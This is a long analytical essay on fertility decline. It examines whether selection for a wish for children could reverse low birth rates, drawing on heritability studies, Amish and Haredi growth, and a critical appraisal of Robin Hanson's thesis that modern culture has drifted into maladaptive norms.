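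Sotala's argument counts against the common inference that low fertility must mean people's values have changed. In both forms of mismatch, the underlying motives stay the same but produce different results. Norms about families have also changed. Newson and colleagues give the example of parents who decide against a third child because they believe every child needs a separate bedroom. We cannot tell from birth rates alone how much of the decline comes from new norms like this one and how much from old motives in new conditions.

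### What low fertility leaves undecided

There is good evidence, at least in rich countries with low fertility, that people have far fewer children than would leave them the most descendants. It is harder to say how far this departs from the past. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies came close to maximizing fitness in local conditions, but they acknowledge that other findings conflict with this. It is also unclear how long the gap will last, which depends partly on whether people who have large families pass on whatever leads them to do so.

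The gap probably extends to some values not directly about children. Someone who cares a lot about education or a career may postpone having children and end up with fewer. If those values reduce the number of descendants, they are maladaptive for the same reason that small families are. The Swedish records suggest this but do not establish it, because Goodman and colleagues recorded people's schooling and income but not their values.

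Low fertility is poor evidence of whether most other values are maladaptive. A love of music, a belief in democracy or a dislike of violence might lower the number of someone's descendants, raise it or make no difference. These values became more common in some countries as births fell, but so did other things, such as car ownership, so the timing alone doesn't show that the values reduced births. To find out whether a value is maladaptive, researchers would have to compare people who hold it with similar people in the same society who don't, and follow their families for several generations, as Goodman and colleagues did for family size. Even this method couldn't test a value that almost everyone in a country shares, because there would be hardly anyone to compare them with.

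## Is selection already favouring people who want more children?

The Swedish records show that people who have more children end up with more descendants. If they also pass on whatever led them to have large families, their descendants will make up a growing share of the population. Selection will then raise average family size, and the gap might start to close even if change doesn't slow, unless new ways of life keep pushing family size back down.

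### How strong the selection is

A taste for sugar can affect how many descendants someone leaves only through other things, such as weight and health, and each link in that chain may be weak. A wish for children affects it almost directly. The breeder's equation shows how much difference this makes. The 100 women in the invented population used earlier have 1.65 children each on average. If we count each mother once per child, the average is 2.39, because a woman with four children counts four times and a childless woman not at all. The selection differential is the gap between the two averages, 0.74 children. In general, when the trait under selection is the number of children itself:

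S = (variance in number of children) / (average number of children)

No trait in that population could be under stronger selection than family size. If the heritability of family size is 0.2, the average rises by 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.15 children a generation, so it goes from 1.65 to about 2.1, replacement level, in three generations. Measured in standard deviations, that is nearly seven times as fast as the taste for sugar changed in the earlier example.

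Selection on the wish for children is weaker than this, because health, luck and finding a partner also affect how many children people have. But it is probably stronger than it was before reliable contraception, as a commenter on Overcoming Bias argued.

### Does family size run in families?

Family size runs in families, though not strongly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes. Among 1,000 mothers and daughters from titled families, all married for at least 15 years, the correlation between their numbers of children was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, the mother's family size accounted for only about 4% of the variation among daughters. In a broader sample that included mothers with shorter marriages, the correlation was only 0.04.

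Studies of most rich countries have found that the link between parents' and children's family sizes grew stronger or held steady during the twentieth century. France is an exception. According to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link was twice as strong for French women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences.

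Parents pass on genes, beliefs and often a social position, so a correlation between their family size and their children's can't show whether the inheritance is genetic or cultural. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, by the economists Collins and Page (2018), reviews several attempts to separate the two. In 1930 R. A. Fisher calculated that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A woman gets half her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother, so a genetic influence should halve with each generation, which roughly matches Fisher's figures. Doubling the figure for mothers gives Fisher's estimate of heritability, about 0.4.

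Fisher's figures are also evidence against simple imitation. If daughters just copied their mothers' family sizes, the grandmother's influence would be about 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04, which is lower than Fisher found. Families must therefore pass on something more durable than the number of children itself, which could be genes, a religion or a family farm.

Twin studies are a better test. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Researchers therefore estimate the heritability of family size by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations were 0.30 and 0.17, heritability would be 0.26, leaving 0.04 for the shared home. This method assumes that identical twins do not influence each other's decisions more than fraternal twins do. Collins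 and Page report heritability estimates of mostly 0.2 to 0.4 in modern populations, and the shared home generally accounts for less than genes do. One American study put the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size at between 0.24 and 0.76.

Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the country's fertility decline and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. This makes sense if genetic differences in how much people want children, or in how carefully they plan, had little effect until couples began to limit births.

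There is also evidence of cultural inheritance. Reviewing earlier research, *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that the link between parents' and children's family sizes is stronger among firstborns. Firstborns get no more of their parents' genes than their siblings do, so upbringing probably matters. But the demographer Martin Kolk found that an additional sibling does not in itself raise a person's fertility. He attributes the resemblance to things that parents and children share, such as preferences or social status.

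Selection can work through both cultural and genetic inheritance, but either can fail. People can abandon their parents' religion and take up their neighbours' habits. Although they keep the genes they inherit, a gene that leads to large families in one environment may not do so in another.

### Two forecasts of a rebound

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the fertility decline as the spread of new lifestyles. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents but pick up lifestyles from the people around them. In a society where everyone has a large family, many people might prefer a life with fewer children but have nobody to learn it from. Once a few people adopt that life, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. Then a slower process begins, as those who still prefer large families have more children and pass on that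 preference.

Selection takes time to raise fertility, as an invented example shows. Suppose nine in ten people take up a new lifestyle and have 1.6 children per couple, while the rest resist it and have 2.6. The average is then 1.7. If everyone marries within their own group and all children inherit their parents' preference, the average passes 2 after four generations, or about a century, when resisters make up 44% of the population. But if another new lifestyle then attracts nine in ten of the resisters, only 4% of people still have large families, and the average falls below 1.7. Kolk and colleagues conclude that fertility will rise over time unless new lifestyles keep arriving quickly, in which case it may stay low.

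Collins and Page added heritability to the method the United Nations uses for its population projections. The UN method assumes that once a country's fertility has finished declining, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and generations of thirty years. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births occurred at random at a constant average rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so S is always one child. Fertility in their model therefore rises by 0.3 children a generation, or 0.05 every five years, no matter how low it starts.

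| | Fertility rate, 2095–2100: UN method | Fertility rate, 2095–2100: heritable fertility | Population in 2100: UN method | Population in 2100: heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 | 660 million | about 800 million |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 | about 500 million | 650 million |

If most couples had about two children, the rise would be slower than the Poisson assumption implies. In the invented population of 100 women, where 40 have two children, S is 0.74 instead of 1, so the rise would be about a quarter slower.

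The forecast has been inaccurate so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that the world fertility rate for 2026 is 2.19 or less, which is already below the level Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. An earlier paper, Collins and Richards's *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), was even less accurate. It proposed that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level, but fertility in most of those countries has fallen since.

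These failures do not show that selection is absent. A steady upward effect of 0.05 children every five years is easy to miss if something else is reducing fertility several times as fast, and postponed births also lower the rates temporarily. Collins and Page said that their projections assumed no new shocks or lifestyles that would reduce fertility. That assumption has not held, so their figures are better evidence of how much selection might raise fertility than of what fertility will be.

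### Why inheritance may not be enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, challenge the idea that high-fertility families must eventually make the whole population grow. Their model has two types of women. High-fertility women have F daughters on average, where F is above 1, and each daughter has a probability p of becoming a high-fertility woman herself. Low-fertility women have fewer than one daughter each. In the simplest version, their daughters all take after them, and the population eventually shrinks if

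p × F < 1

If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each but only 80% of those daughters follow them, for example, each woman leaves 0.96 successors.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch from high to low fertility or from low to high. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters also have high fertility. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. The population would eventually shrink by about 1.3% a generation, even though mothers and daughters would closely resemble each other in fertility.

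However, selection can favour larger families even while the population shrinks. If high-fertility women started as a tenth of the population in this example, they would make up nearly two-thirds after two generations and would settle at about three-quarters, while the total population fell.

Collins and Page also assume imperfect inheritance, but the two papers differ on what happens to children who do not take after their parents. In Collins and Page's model, the children of large families fall back towards the average of their parents' generation. Because there are so many of them, the new average is slightly higher, and the next generation starts from there. In the model of Arenberg and colleagues, children who leave the high-fertility group take up a way of life with fixed, low fertility, so every departure cancels part of the gain. Collins and Page's assumption suits a trait that depends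 on many genes in an unchanging environment, while the two-type model better describes religions and other ways of life that people can leave.

Arenberg and colleagues add that high fertility may itself fall. They examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's annual births. In all but two, later generations of women had fewer children by age 30 than earlier ones. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and found a decline in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s.

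The economist Tom Vogl finds that as a country's fertility approaches replacement level, the link between parents' and children's family sizes strengthens and raises average fertility. But Arenberg and colleagues cite his work as evidence that this effect has historically been small and that the correlations remain low. So selection seems to be slowing the decline in fertility in most populations without reversing it.

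### Fifteen doublings

In *Our Big Oops*, an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says that two small religious groups, the Amish and the Haredim, have been doubling every twenty years and would come to dominate the world in a few centuries. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, and the Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews. At that rate, a population would double fifteen times in three centuries, making it 32,768 times as large.

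According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), 421,200 Amish live in North America. The profile gives a doubling time of about 20 years, which would multiply the population by 32,768 in three centuries, to 13.8 billion, more than the present population of the world. But the profile's own counts imply slower growth. The population has risen by 32% since 2017, which means a doubling time of about 22 years, and at that rate it would reach 4.7 billion in three centuries. Growth over the last year was about 2.5%, which implies a doubling time of 28 years and a population of 680 million after three centuries. A single year's estimate may be unreliable, but small differences in the growth rate clearly matter a great deal over that long a period.

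Hanson compares these groups with the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling equally fast for three centuries. But Christianity spread largely by conversion. The Amish do not seek converts, and Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* counts only several dozen outsiders who have joined, so their growth depends almost entirely on how many of their own children stay.

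Elizabethtown College reports that Amish families average about five children and that typically 85% or more of young people join the church. If all the children survive and those who stay all marry within the group, each generation is 5/2 × 0.85 ≈ 2.1 times as large as the last. With 25-year generations, the population would double every 23 years, close to the recent rate. The table shows what happens over twelve generations if families become smaller or more children leave.

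| Children per couple | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Amish population after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | × 2.5 | 25 billion |
| 5 | 85% | × 2.125 | 3.6 billion |
| 5 | 60% | × 1.5 | 55 million |
| 5 | 40% | × 1 | 421,200 |
| 3 | 85% | × 1.275 | 7.8 million |
| 3 | 60% | × 0.9 | 119,000 |

In *The Insular Fertile Future*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledges that it isn't obvious such groups can sustain their growth, because many of their young people leave. He concludes that the likely winners are groups that combine high fertility with enough isolation to keep their children.

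### The record of high-fertility groups

The Amish have so far kept both fertility and retention high. Wasao, Anderson and Mpody (2021), in *The persistently high fertility of a North American population*, returned to a population of Ohio Amish that researchers had studied 25 years before and found that fertility was still high. Retention seems to have risen over the past century, and The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites evidence for this from Steven Nolt, who directs Elizabethtown's centre for Amish studies. This may be because the families most inclined to leave have already left, but stronger Amish schools or a wider gap between Amish and mainstream life could also explain it.

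Selection can also act on differences among the Amish. The American Spectator reports modest signs that speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the Amish home language, use birth control from about age 35, but no such signs among those who live on farms without phones. If the strictest groups have the most children and those children stay in them, the Amish as a whole may become stricter.

The evidence here on the Haredim covers only the United States. Stone (2023), in *Ultra-Orthodox fertility and marriage in the United States*, identified them in census surveys by their use of Yiddish. Married Haredi women have children at about twice the rate of American wives generally, but slowly enough to suggest that some use birth control. Times and Seasons' *Amish and Haredi Family Sizes* (2025) finds that Yiddish-speaking families have been getting larger, but notes that this may only reflect the disappearance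 of less religious Yiddish speakers. Language is also a poor guide to retention, because people who leave the community and stop speaking Yiddish at home are no longer counted. These figures are consistent with fast growth but do not establish Hanson's twenty-year doubling time.

In his 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson instead named Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups growing much faster than the societies around them. None of the three is a strong example today. Hutterites, who live in communal farming colonies, were once demographers' standard example of fertility without birth control. They had around ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century, but their families have since become much smaller. Utah, where Mormons are the largest religious group, now has a fertility rate below replacement. The Hmong are an ethnic group from China and South-East Asia. Many came to the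 United States as refugees, and high fertility among recent refugees is weak evidence of how many children their grandchildren will have.

Anyone looking for fast-growing groups today will find those whose fertility has not yet fallen. The Amish may be an exception, since they have stayed separate for so long, but an observer in 1950 could have said much the same of the Hutterites, whose fertility has since fallen.

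Amish population growth may also undermine the isolation that makes it possible. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that hundreds of millions of Amish could not all live in small rural communities, and that those who moved to cities would meet the culture they had avoided. There are already signs of pressure on land. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists the search for affordable farmland and non-farm work among their reasons.

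### Selecting for a moving target

Hanson doubts that selection is about to reverse the fertility decline. In one post, he found it suspicious that selection had not done so in the declining Greek and Roman empires or during the last few centuries. One commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that the Roman case is doubtful, citing classical demography research suggesting that the empire's population was nearly stationary, even if some elite families limited their heirs. Others argued that selection could act less on the desire for children in the past, when contraception was less reliable and keeping children alive mattered more than wanting them.

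In recent centuries, a series of changes has lowered fertility, including lower child mortality, higher incomes, paid work for women and better contraception. Each may have altered which people had large families. For example, where richer people once had more children than poorer people but now have fewer, selection may now work against traits leading to wealth that it once favoured.

Geneticists measure this problem with a genetic correlation, which is the extent to which the genes that raise a trait in one environment also raise it in another. Suppose selection has added 0.9 children over three generations, and then the environment changes, with a genetic correlation of 0.5 between old and new. If heritability and the spread of family sizes stay the same, only 0.45 of the gain carries over. The change may also lower everyone's fertility, leaving the average lower than it was before selection.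 Collins and Page acknowledge evidence that different genes may influence fertility in different countries, which suggests that the correlation can be well below 1.

Collins and Page reply that future shocks may have less effect. People in rich countries already have almost complete control over births, and child mortality is close to zero, so neither can change much more. A new shock would have to lower fertility among people whose families stayed large through all the earlier ones. This argument is reasonable for further shocks of a familiar kind, but Collins and Page also mention virtual reality and new medical technologies as possible shocks of a different kind.

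Some traits would keep their effect on fertility through such changes better than others. Carelessness may lead to more children when contraception means taking a pill every day, but not once people use implants that work for years. A strong wish for children should raise fertility under either method, and probably under most future ones. But its effect would still depend on finding a partner and being able to afford a home, and could shrink considerably if those became harder.

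## Has modern culture drifted away from what selection favours?

New ways of life can cancel any increase in family size that selection produces, and Hanson thinks the process that creates those ways of life has gone wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview for the newsletter Nothing Human, he says he came to this view through fertility, after counting about half a dozen cultural trends that reduce births and wondering why they all pushed in the same direction. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultural evolution used to keep people's shared norms adaptive, but that people have accidentally broken it over the last three centuries.

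### Four quantities

Hanson pictures cultural evolution as a cloud of points that has to stay close to a moving target. Each point is a culture, positioned according to its norms. Cultures close to the target grow and split, while those far from it shrink or disappear. The process can work even if most cultures miss the target, as long as some happen to lie where it is going, because those will grow and replace the rest.

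How well cultures keep up with what selection favours depends on how much they vary, how strongly selection acts on them, how fast the environment changes, and how fast norms change for reasons unrelated to selection. Hanson thinks all four have become worse since 1700, with less variety, weaker selection, faster environmental change, and faster drift in norms.

| Quantity | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
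| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single world elite |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility act slowly |
| Environmental change | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Internal change | People tried to do as their parents had done | People admire activists who change norms |

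The count of peasant cultures is plausible as a count of villages, since the world had about 600 million people in 1700 and Hanson has in mind communities of around a thousand. But neighbouring villages often shared a language, a church and rules about marriage, so many of them were not independent cultures. Hanson allows for exceptions such as Christianity, but they matter a good deal because selection on marriage customs was weak if the neighbour that replaced a failing village had the same ones, as Turchin found with the clans of New Guinea.

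Cultural variety then fell in two stages. First, states turned peasants into citizens by imposing a common language, common measures and a national market, as France did in the late nineteenth century. Hanson thinks that over the last century the elites of those nations have become so alike that an ambitious young person from any country would fit into any international organisation.

Hanson gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the four quantities combine. Suppose that selection closes a fixed share, c, of the gap in every generation. Meanwhile the environment moves the best norm away by v, and internal change carries the actual norm a further b in the wrong direction. The gap settles at the size where these forces balance:

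gap = (v + b) / c

Variety and selection pressure both affect c, since selection can favour a better norm only if some culture already has it. With invented numbers, if v + b is 0.1 and selection closes 10% of the gap each generation, the gap settles at 1. If v + b rises tenfold to 1 and selection closes only 1%, the gap settles at 100, a hundredfold increase. But after twelve generations, or about three centuries, it would have reached only about 12, so most of the damage would still be to come.

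Variety also protects against random change. Suppose every culture's norm moves one unit up or down at random in each generation. After twelve generations, about 23% of cultures will be back where they started, so out of 100,000 cultures, more than 22,000 could grow and replace the others. A single world culture would have a 77% chance of ending up somewhere else, and there would be no other culture to replace it.

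Overcoming Bias' *Abstraction Worsens Drift* suggests one reason internal change may have sped up. People now inherit more of their values as abstract goals and fewer as specific rituals. Abstract goals go out of date less quickly, but they are harder to copy because learners have to infer them from what other people do. If a hundred people learned from a hundred different role models, their errors would largely cancel, and the error in the group's average would be about a tenth of a typical individual's, but if they learned from the same film, they might all make the same mistake.

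A commenter on Overcoming Bias who writes the newsletter Exploring Cooperation mostly blames the speed of change, which he thinks has overwhelmed people's collective ability to adapt. Hanson replied that the other three quantities have worsened too. Under the formula, if v alone had risen tenfold, the gap in the example would settle at 10, and returning v to its old level would eventually bring it back to 1. If c has fallen as well, slowing environmental change would reverse only part of the increase in the gap.

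### Why norms and not technology

Hanson thinks cultural evolution still works in technology and business practice, which he says are improving at record rates because one person or firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that people have to share. His example is paying for organs, which only Iran allows (the transcript prints "donations", but unpaid donation is legal in most countries). Nobody elsewhere can try the practice and show that it works. People enforce conformity on different scales for different behaviours, and Hanson is most concerned about the legal and moral rules that almost the whole world enforces.

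He compares these norms with the features that define a species. Two animals can have offspring only if they share much of their basic structure, so this structure hardly varies within a species, and selection among its members cannot easily improve it. It changes mainly because some species multiply while others die out. By analogy, a norm that everyone in a culture must follow can improve only if cultures with better norms replace cultures with worse ones, and that requires many cultures.

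Hanson points to reefs, rainforests and rivers as evidence that this slower kind of selection matters. These fragmented habitats contain many small species, and he says more of today's life descends from those species than from species in large, uniform habitats. He similarly claims that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. Ivan asked whether the difference between habitats was twenty per cent or a factor of ten. Hanson called it "substantial" and said he would have to go back to the papers.

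Even a large difference would not prove much about cultures. Reefs and rainforests are also warm and full of food, which might explain their many species without fragmentation. An industry may have many small firms because it is young and still has easy discoveries to make. Selection between units can also matter more for species than for norms, because cultures can borrow features from one another and species usually cannot. Slavery, for example, lost its legal standing almost everywhere, but the populations that had practised it did not die out. Ivan observed that finance departments in different companies may similarly have more in common with one another than with the engineers in their own company.

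Hanson accepts that people still copy others, mostly the world's elites, but he thinks the marks of status people use to choose whom to copy are becoming maladaptive. Unlike farmers who copy a crop, people who copy an elite's views on marriage get no early sign of whether they chose well. The title of Hanson's September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, summarizes the point.

### Does drift explain the trends?

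In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson calls low fertility the most plausible result of drift. He also suggests several other trends, each with at least one rival explanation.

| Trend | Rival explanation | Does drift explain it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Small families | Wealth, contraception, costly schooling | Partly, since norms clearly matter |
| Drug addiction | Stronger and cheaper drugs | No |
| More mental illness | Wider diagnosis and more willingness to report it | Unclear, because the size of the rise is uncertain |
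| Complex law and heavy regulation | Larger economies, new technology, lobbying | No |
| High spending on education and medicine | Wealth and signalling | No |

The rival explanation in the last row is Hanson's own. His 2009 essay attributed the extra spending to an old habit of showing off in times of plenty, which requires wealth but no change in anyone's values. Drug use can also be explained without cultural drift. The Efe, for example, walked for hours to get tobacco because it had become available.

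The evidence that culture has drifted away from what selection favours is stronger for fertility, but random drift is an unlikely explanation. If each of six norms were equally likely to move either way, all six would move towards fewer births only one time in 64. Something is probably pushing them in the same direction. It could be a shared elite culture, as Hanson thinks, or conditions that many countries now share, such as low child mortality and long schooling. The very low birth rates of Iran, Thailand and Colombia fit both explanations.

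Other evidence shows that norms have an effect of their own. Amish couples live in the same country as their neighbours, with the same contraceptives on sale, and have about five children. Colleran's evidence that fertility decline spreads among people who share a language or religion points the same way. But none of this shows that a loss of variety or of selection pressure changed the norms. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, roughly a hundred years before the campaign that Hanson says turned peasants into Frenchmen. The loss of peasant cultures therefore did not start the decline in France, though it may have helped it along. (Modern wealth did not start it either.)

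Low fertility also can't serve as an independent test of the theory, because Hanson developed the theory to explain it. He has polled people about which trends are problems, and in a post discussed on Overcoming Bias he was surprised by how many chose complex law and tolerance of mental problems. But such a poll measures what people dislike, not whether a trend is maladaptive, meaning that it reduces fitness. Hanson gives no estimate of how any trend other than small families affects descendants.

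### Modernism and decadence

Hanson has applied his theory to two broader changes. One is modernism, the break with traditional forms in the arts in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Part of his explanation is that people rightly credited invention with industrial success, which made it very prestigious, so cultural elites competed to lead movements that looked innovative. He asked what signs the modernists had seen that their old values were broken, which suggests he doubts that they had good ones.

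He told readers of Overcoming Bias that he knew of no other explanation to compare with his, and they offered several. Some thought the modernists were reacting to industrial work, colonial brutality and war on a new scale. This explanation has some merit, although painters and composers had broken with tradition before the war began in 1914. Another reader argued that machines had made older styles cheap to imitate, so artists who wanted to remain exclusive had to invent new ones. That fits painting after the arrival of photography, but it doesn't explain why poetry also changed, since no machine of the 1920s could write a poem. A third reader thought the break with tradition was exaggerated, since T. S. Eliot and Ezra Pound were steeped in Dante and the classics.

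All of these accounts could be partly true, and Hanson's is a reasonable addition. But his account tells us little about maladaptation, because nobody has shown that modernist art led anyone to leave fewer descendants. When a reader asked how to tell which changes are maladaptive, Hanson answered that changes selection does not constrain are maladaptive on average, but that it is much harder to say which ones.

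The other change is what he calls decadence, including more sex, more entertainment and fewer children. He thinks people naturally tend to be selfish and short-sighted, and that older norms restrained these tendencies. When conditions change quickly, those norms do less to promote cooperation and investment in the future, so people become more selfish and short-sighted again.

A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that greater wealth gives people good reason to spend more on pleasure, and that contraception gives them good reason to worry less about chastity. Hanson said that this feels reasonable but asked whether it is adaptive. His question is fair, because a change can have an understandable cause and still reduce fitness. But if wealth and contraception are enough to produce the change, it is a case of mismatch, in which old motives operate in new conditions, and it would have happened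 even if the world still had 100,000 cultures.

Another reader asked whether earlier periods of decadence had also come from drift and, if so, why they had not produced modernism. Pursuing that question would test Hanson's theory better than his own two cases do, because both were familiar before he applied the theory to them. If he is right, decadence should be common in large, peaceful and culturally uniform empires, and rare among small states that are often at war. Testing this would require a definition of decadence that historians could apply without knowing which empires later fell.

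### Can drift have a direction?

In population genetics "drift" means random change, so several readers objected to using the word for a trend. Hanson replied that he means "change not driven or disciplined by selection", and that such change "needn't have mean zero", so it can have a consistent direction. If selection was holding a norm in place against some other tendency, the norm will move in the direction of that tendency once selection weakens.

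This answers the complaint about the word, but the theory still covers very different processes. Random copying errors should take separate societies in different directions, a return to human nature should take them all in the same direction, and competition for status might do either. According to a reader of Overcoming Bias, Boyd and Richerson see small families as something like the peacock's tail, which spreads because peahens choose it even though it makes survival harder. Hanson replied that they blame dysfunctional marks of status, and that those marks had drifted because selection did not correct them. The two descriptions are compatible but emphasise different causes. If small families spread because people admire those who have them, cultural selection is strong but works against genetic fitness. In that case, more cultural variety would help only if groups with larger families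 grew or won imitators fast enough to outweigh that admiration.

### Might the new norms suit the new world?

A fast-changing world may need fast-changing norms. Several readers made this point about Victorian ideals, which they thought had become too strict or had never served a practical purpose. Hanson's claim that undisciplined change is maladaptive on average seems strongest when the old norm was close to the best one, because any change then makes things worse. After two centuries of industrial growth, many old norms may be far from the best.

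Suppose the harm a norm does is the square of its distance from the best norm, so that a norm ten units away does 100 units of harm. A random step of one unit is equally likely to raise the harm to 121 or lower it to 81. The average is 101, so random change is harmful on average, as Hanson says. But half of the steps help, and the average loss is one unit, compared with the 100 units of harm the norm does if it stays where it is. If even 53% of steps help, changing the norm is better on average than leaving it alone. The main question is therefore whether people have even a weak ability to tell better norms from worse ones.

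### Can people correct norms by reasoning?

Some of Hanson's readers think modern societies can correct their own mistakes. One said that scientists now breed crops and design vaccines, so a society no longer has to die in a famine or plague for a better one to replace it. Another, whose job is to track shifts in public sentiment, argued on Overcoming Bias that people correct their beliefs when those beliefs conflict with experience. For instance, investors who believe conspiracy theories lose money, and working from home became common after the pandemic forced firms to try it. He admitted that this kind of correction doesn't help with fertility.

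That exception is important because nobody can quickly check how a marriage norm affects descendants. Investors, by contrast, soon learn of their losses, and firms could see within months whether people worked well at home.

Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) suggests that, on some questions, open debate with limited resources could systematically favour the wrong side. Debate usually favours people who are right, because they can prove their case more easily, and with unlimited evidence, experiments and time it might always do so. But Henrich's work describes useful traditions that nobody can explain. When a reformer points out the drawbacks of such a tradition, its defenders may not know what it is for.

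Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, says that rapid changes in norms come mostly from cultural evolution, not from reason. Overcoming Bias' *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias* adds that people trust prestigious activists too readily because they seem sincere, and don't ask how well their advice has worked. A reader pointed out that some writers foresaw falling birth rates. Auguste Comte apparently warned in the 1850s that equality between the sexes would endanger the species, and the American campaigner Anthony Comstock said much the same of contraception in the 1870s. Hanson replied that a few correct conclusions do not show that reason reliably leads to them. He is right, since a fair assessment would also count the predictions of social ruin that failed.

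Another reader asked whether Hanson's argument undermines itself, since he has to reason about what is adaptive to make it. He answered that he only needs to reason about the four quantities. This answer works, because a fault in how culture evolves can be identified without knowing what the fault will lead to, but it limits what he can conclude. Such a fault is a reason to expect culture to drift from what is adaptive, but finding out how far it has drifted still requires examining the culture itself.

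### Is there really one world culture?

Critics also doubt that cultural variety has fallen as far as Hanson claims. One reader thought global uniformity had peaked with American power and mass television, and that China's rise and the splitting of the internet were reversing it. Another said that uniformity comes and goes. Rome gave Europe a common elite culture, and so did the Catholic Church until printing and Protestantism broke that culture up. Steamships and telegraphs later gave the world a common elite culture, before the upheavals of the early twentieth century.

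Hanson replied that recent differences are much shallower than old ones, and that over centuries the trend has unmistakably been towards integration. Another reader added that people in different online communities still live under the same laws. These replies work well for some norms. Two online groups may despise each other's politics while both send their children to school until 18 and expect them to marry late, if at all. Societies still differ greatly on other norms, including religion, divorce and the position of women. Hanson himself says that each behaviour has its own scale of conformity, so the claim that there is a single world culture needs to be checked for each norm.

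Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, largely accepts his diagnosis, agreeing that the world has an extremely maladapted monoculture that is rapidly getting worse. But it doubts that anyone can forecast the consequences over centuries.

### Nostalgia, and the Amish as a cure

One objection to Hanson is that people in any century might have said what he says. A reader remarked that someone living in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and gay couples in public, and would have thought such changes "horrifically maladaptive". But whether a norm reduces the number of descendants does not depend on how it would have looked to people in 1500, or on how it looks now. When someone else accused Hanson of romanticising the past, he said that his goal was to tell the truth, whatever bad motives might lead other people to the same belief.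 The objection does not weaken his argument from the four quantities, but it somewhat weakens his list of trends, because long lists of modern failings are easy to write and he has not measured how most of the items affect fitness.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes the opposite objection. If liberal Western culture dies out and the Amish replace it, cultural evolution has done what it should, and it is hard to see in what sense it is broken. Hanson's answer in *Our Big Oops* is that the winners would in time build another rich, peaceful and uniform world, which would also drift. On this view selection still works, but only by letting whole civilisations fail. This claim is narrower than the claim that people have broken cultural evolution, and easier to defend.

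### What would count against the thesis

Hanson's claim is about the average effect of many changes, so no single harmless or useful change can refute it. A fair test would choose a set of norms before anyone knew how they affected fitness, then compare people or societies that differ in them. If the norms that spread fastest among elites led to as many descendants as the norms they replaced, that would cast serious doubt on his claim.

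The four quantities worsened earlier in some countries than in others, which allows another test. If Hanson is right, places that kept more local variety, or joined the world elite culture later, should have kept more adaptive norms than equally rich places that joined early. If income, schooling and child mortality predict birth rates just as well without measures of variety or contact with elites, drift adds nothing to the explanation of birth rates.

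The Cold War provides a rough version of this comparison. The Soviet bloc and the West had rival elites and limited contact, yet fertility fell below replacement in both Russia and the United States during the 1960s and 1970s. This suggests that shared conditions such as city life, schooling and paid work for women mattered more than a shared elite. The evidence is weak because both sides had already turned peasants into citizens and admired people who broke with tradition.

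The clearest evidence against Hanson would be if several rich countries noticed that their norms were keeping births low, changed those norms, and returned to replacement fertility within a generation or two. If most of the rise came from people who used to have small families, and not from the growth of groups like the Amish, people would have corrected a shared norm without waiting for selection to do it.

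## Will change slow down, and would competition then return?

Hanson thinks at least one cause of the gap must eventually weaken, because the economy cannot keep growing at close to its present rate. He also expects competition to return once growth slows. The case for an eventual slowdown is good, though the slowdown could be thousands of years away. The return of competition depends on several further premises.

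### Ten thousand doublings

In his 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that income doubles only once a century, much more slowly than it does now. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so income would grow by a factor of

2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰

which he rounds to 10³⁰⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support some 10²⁹⁴⁰ economies the size of today's.

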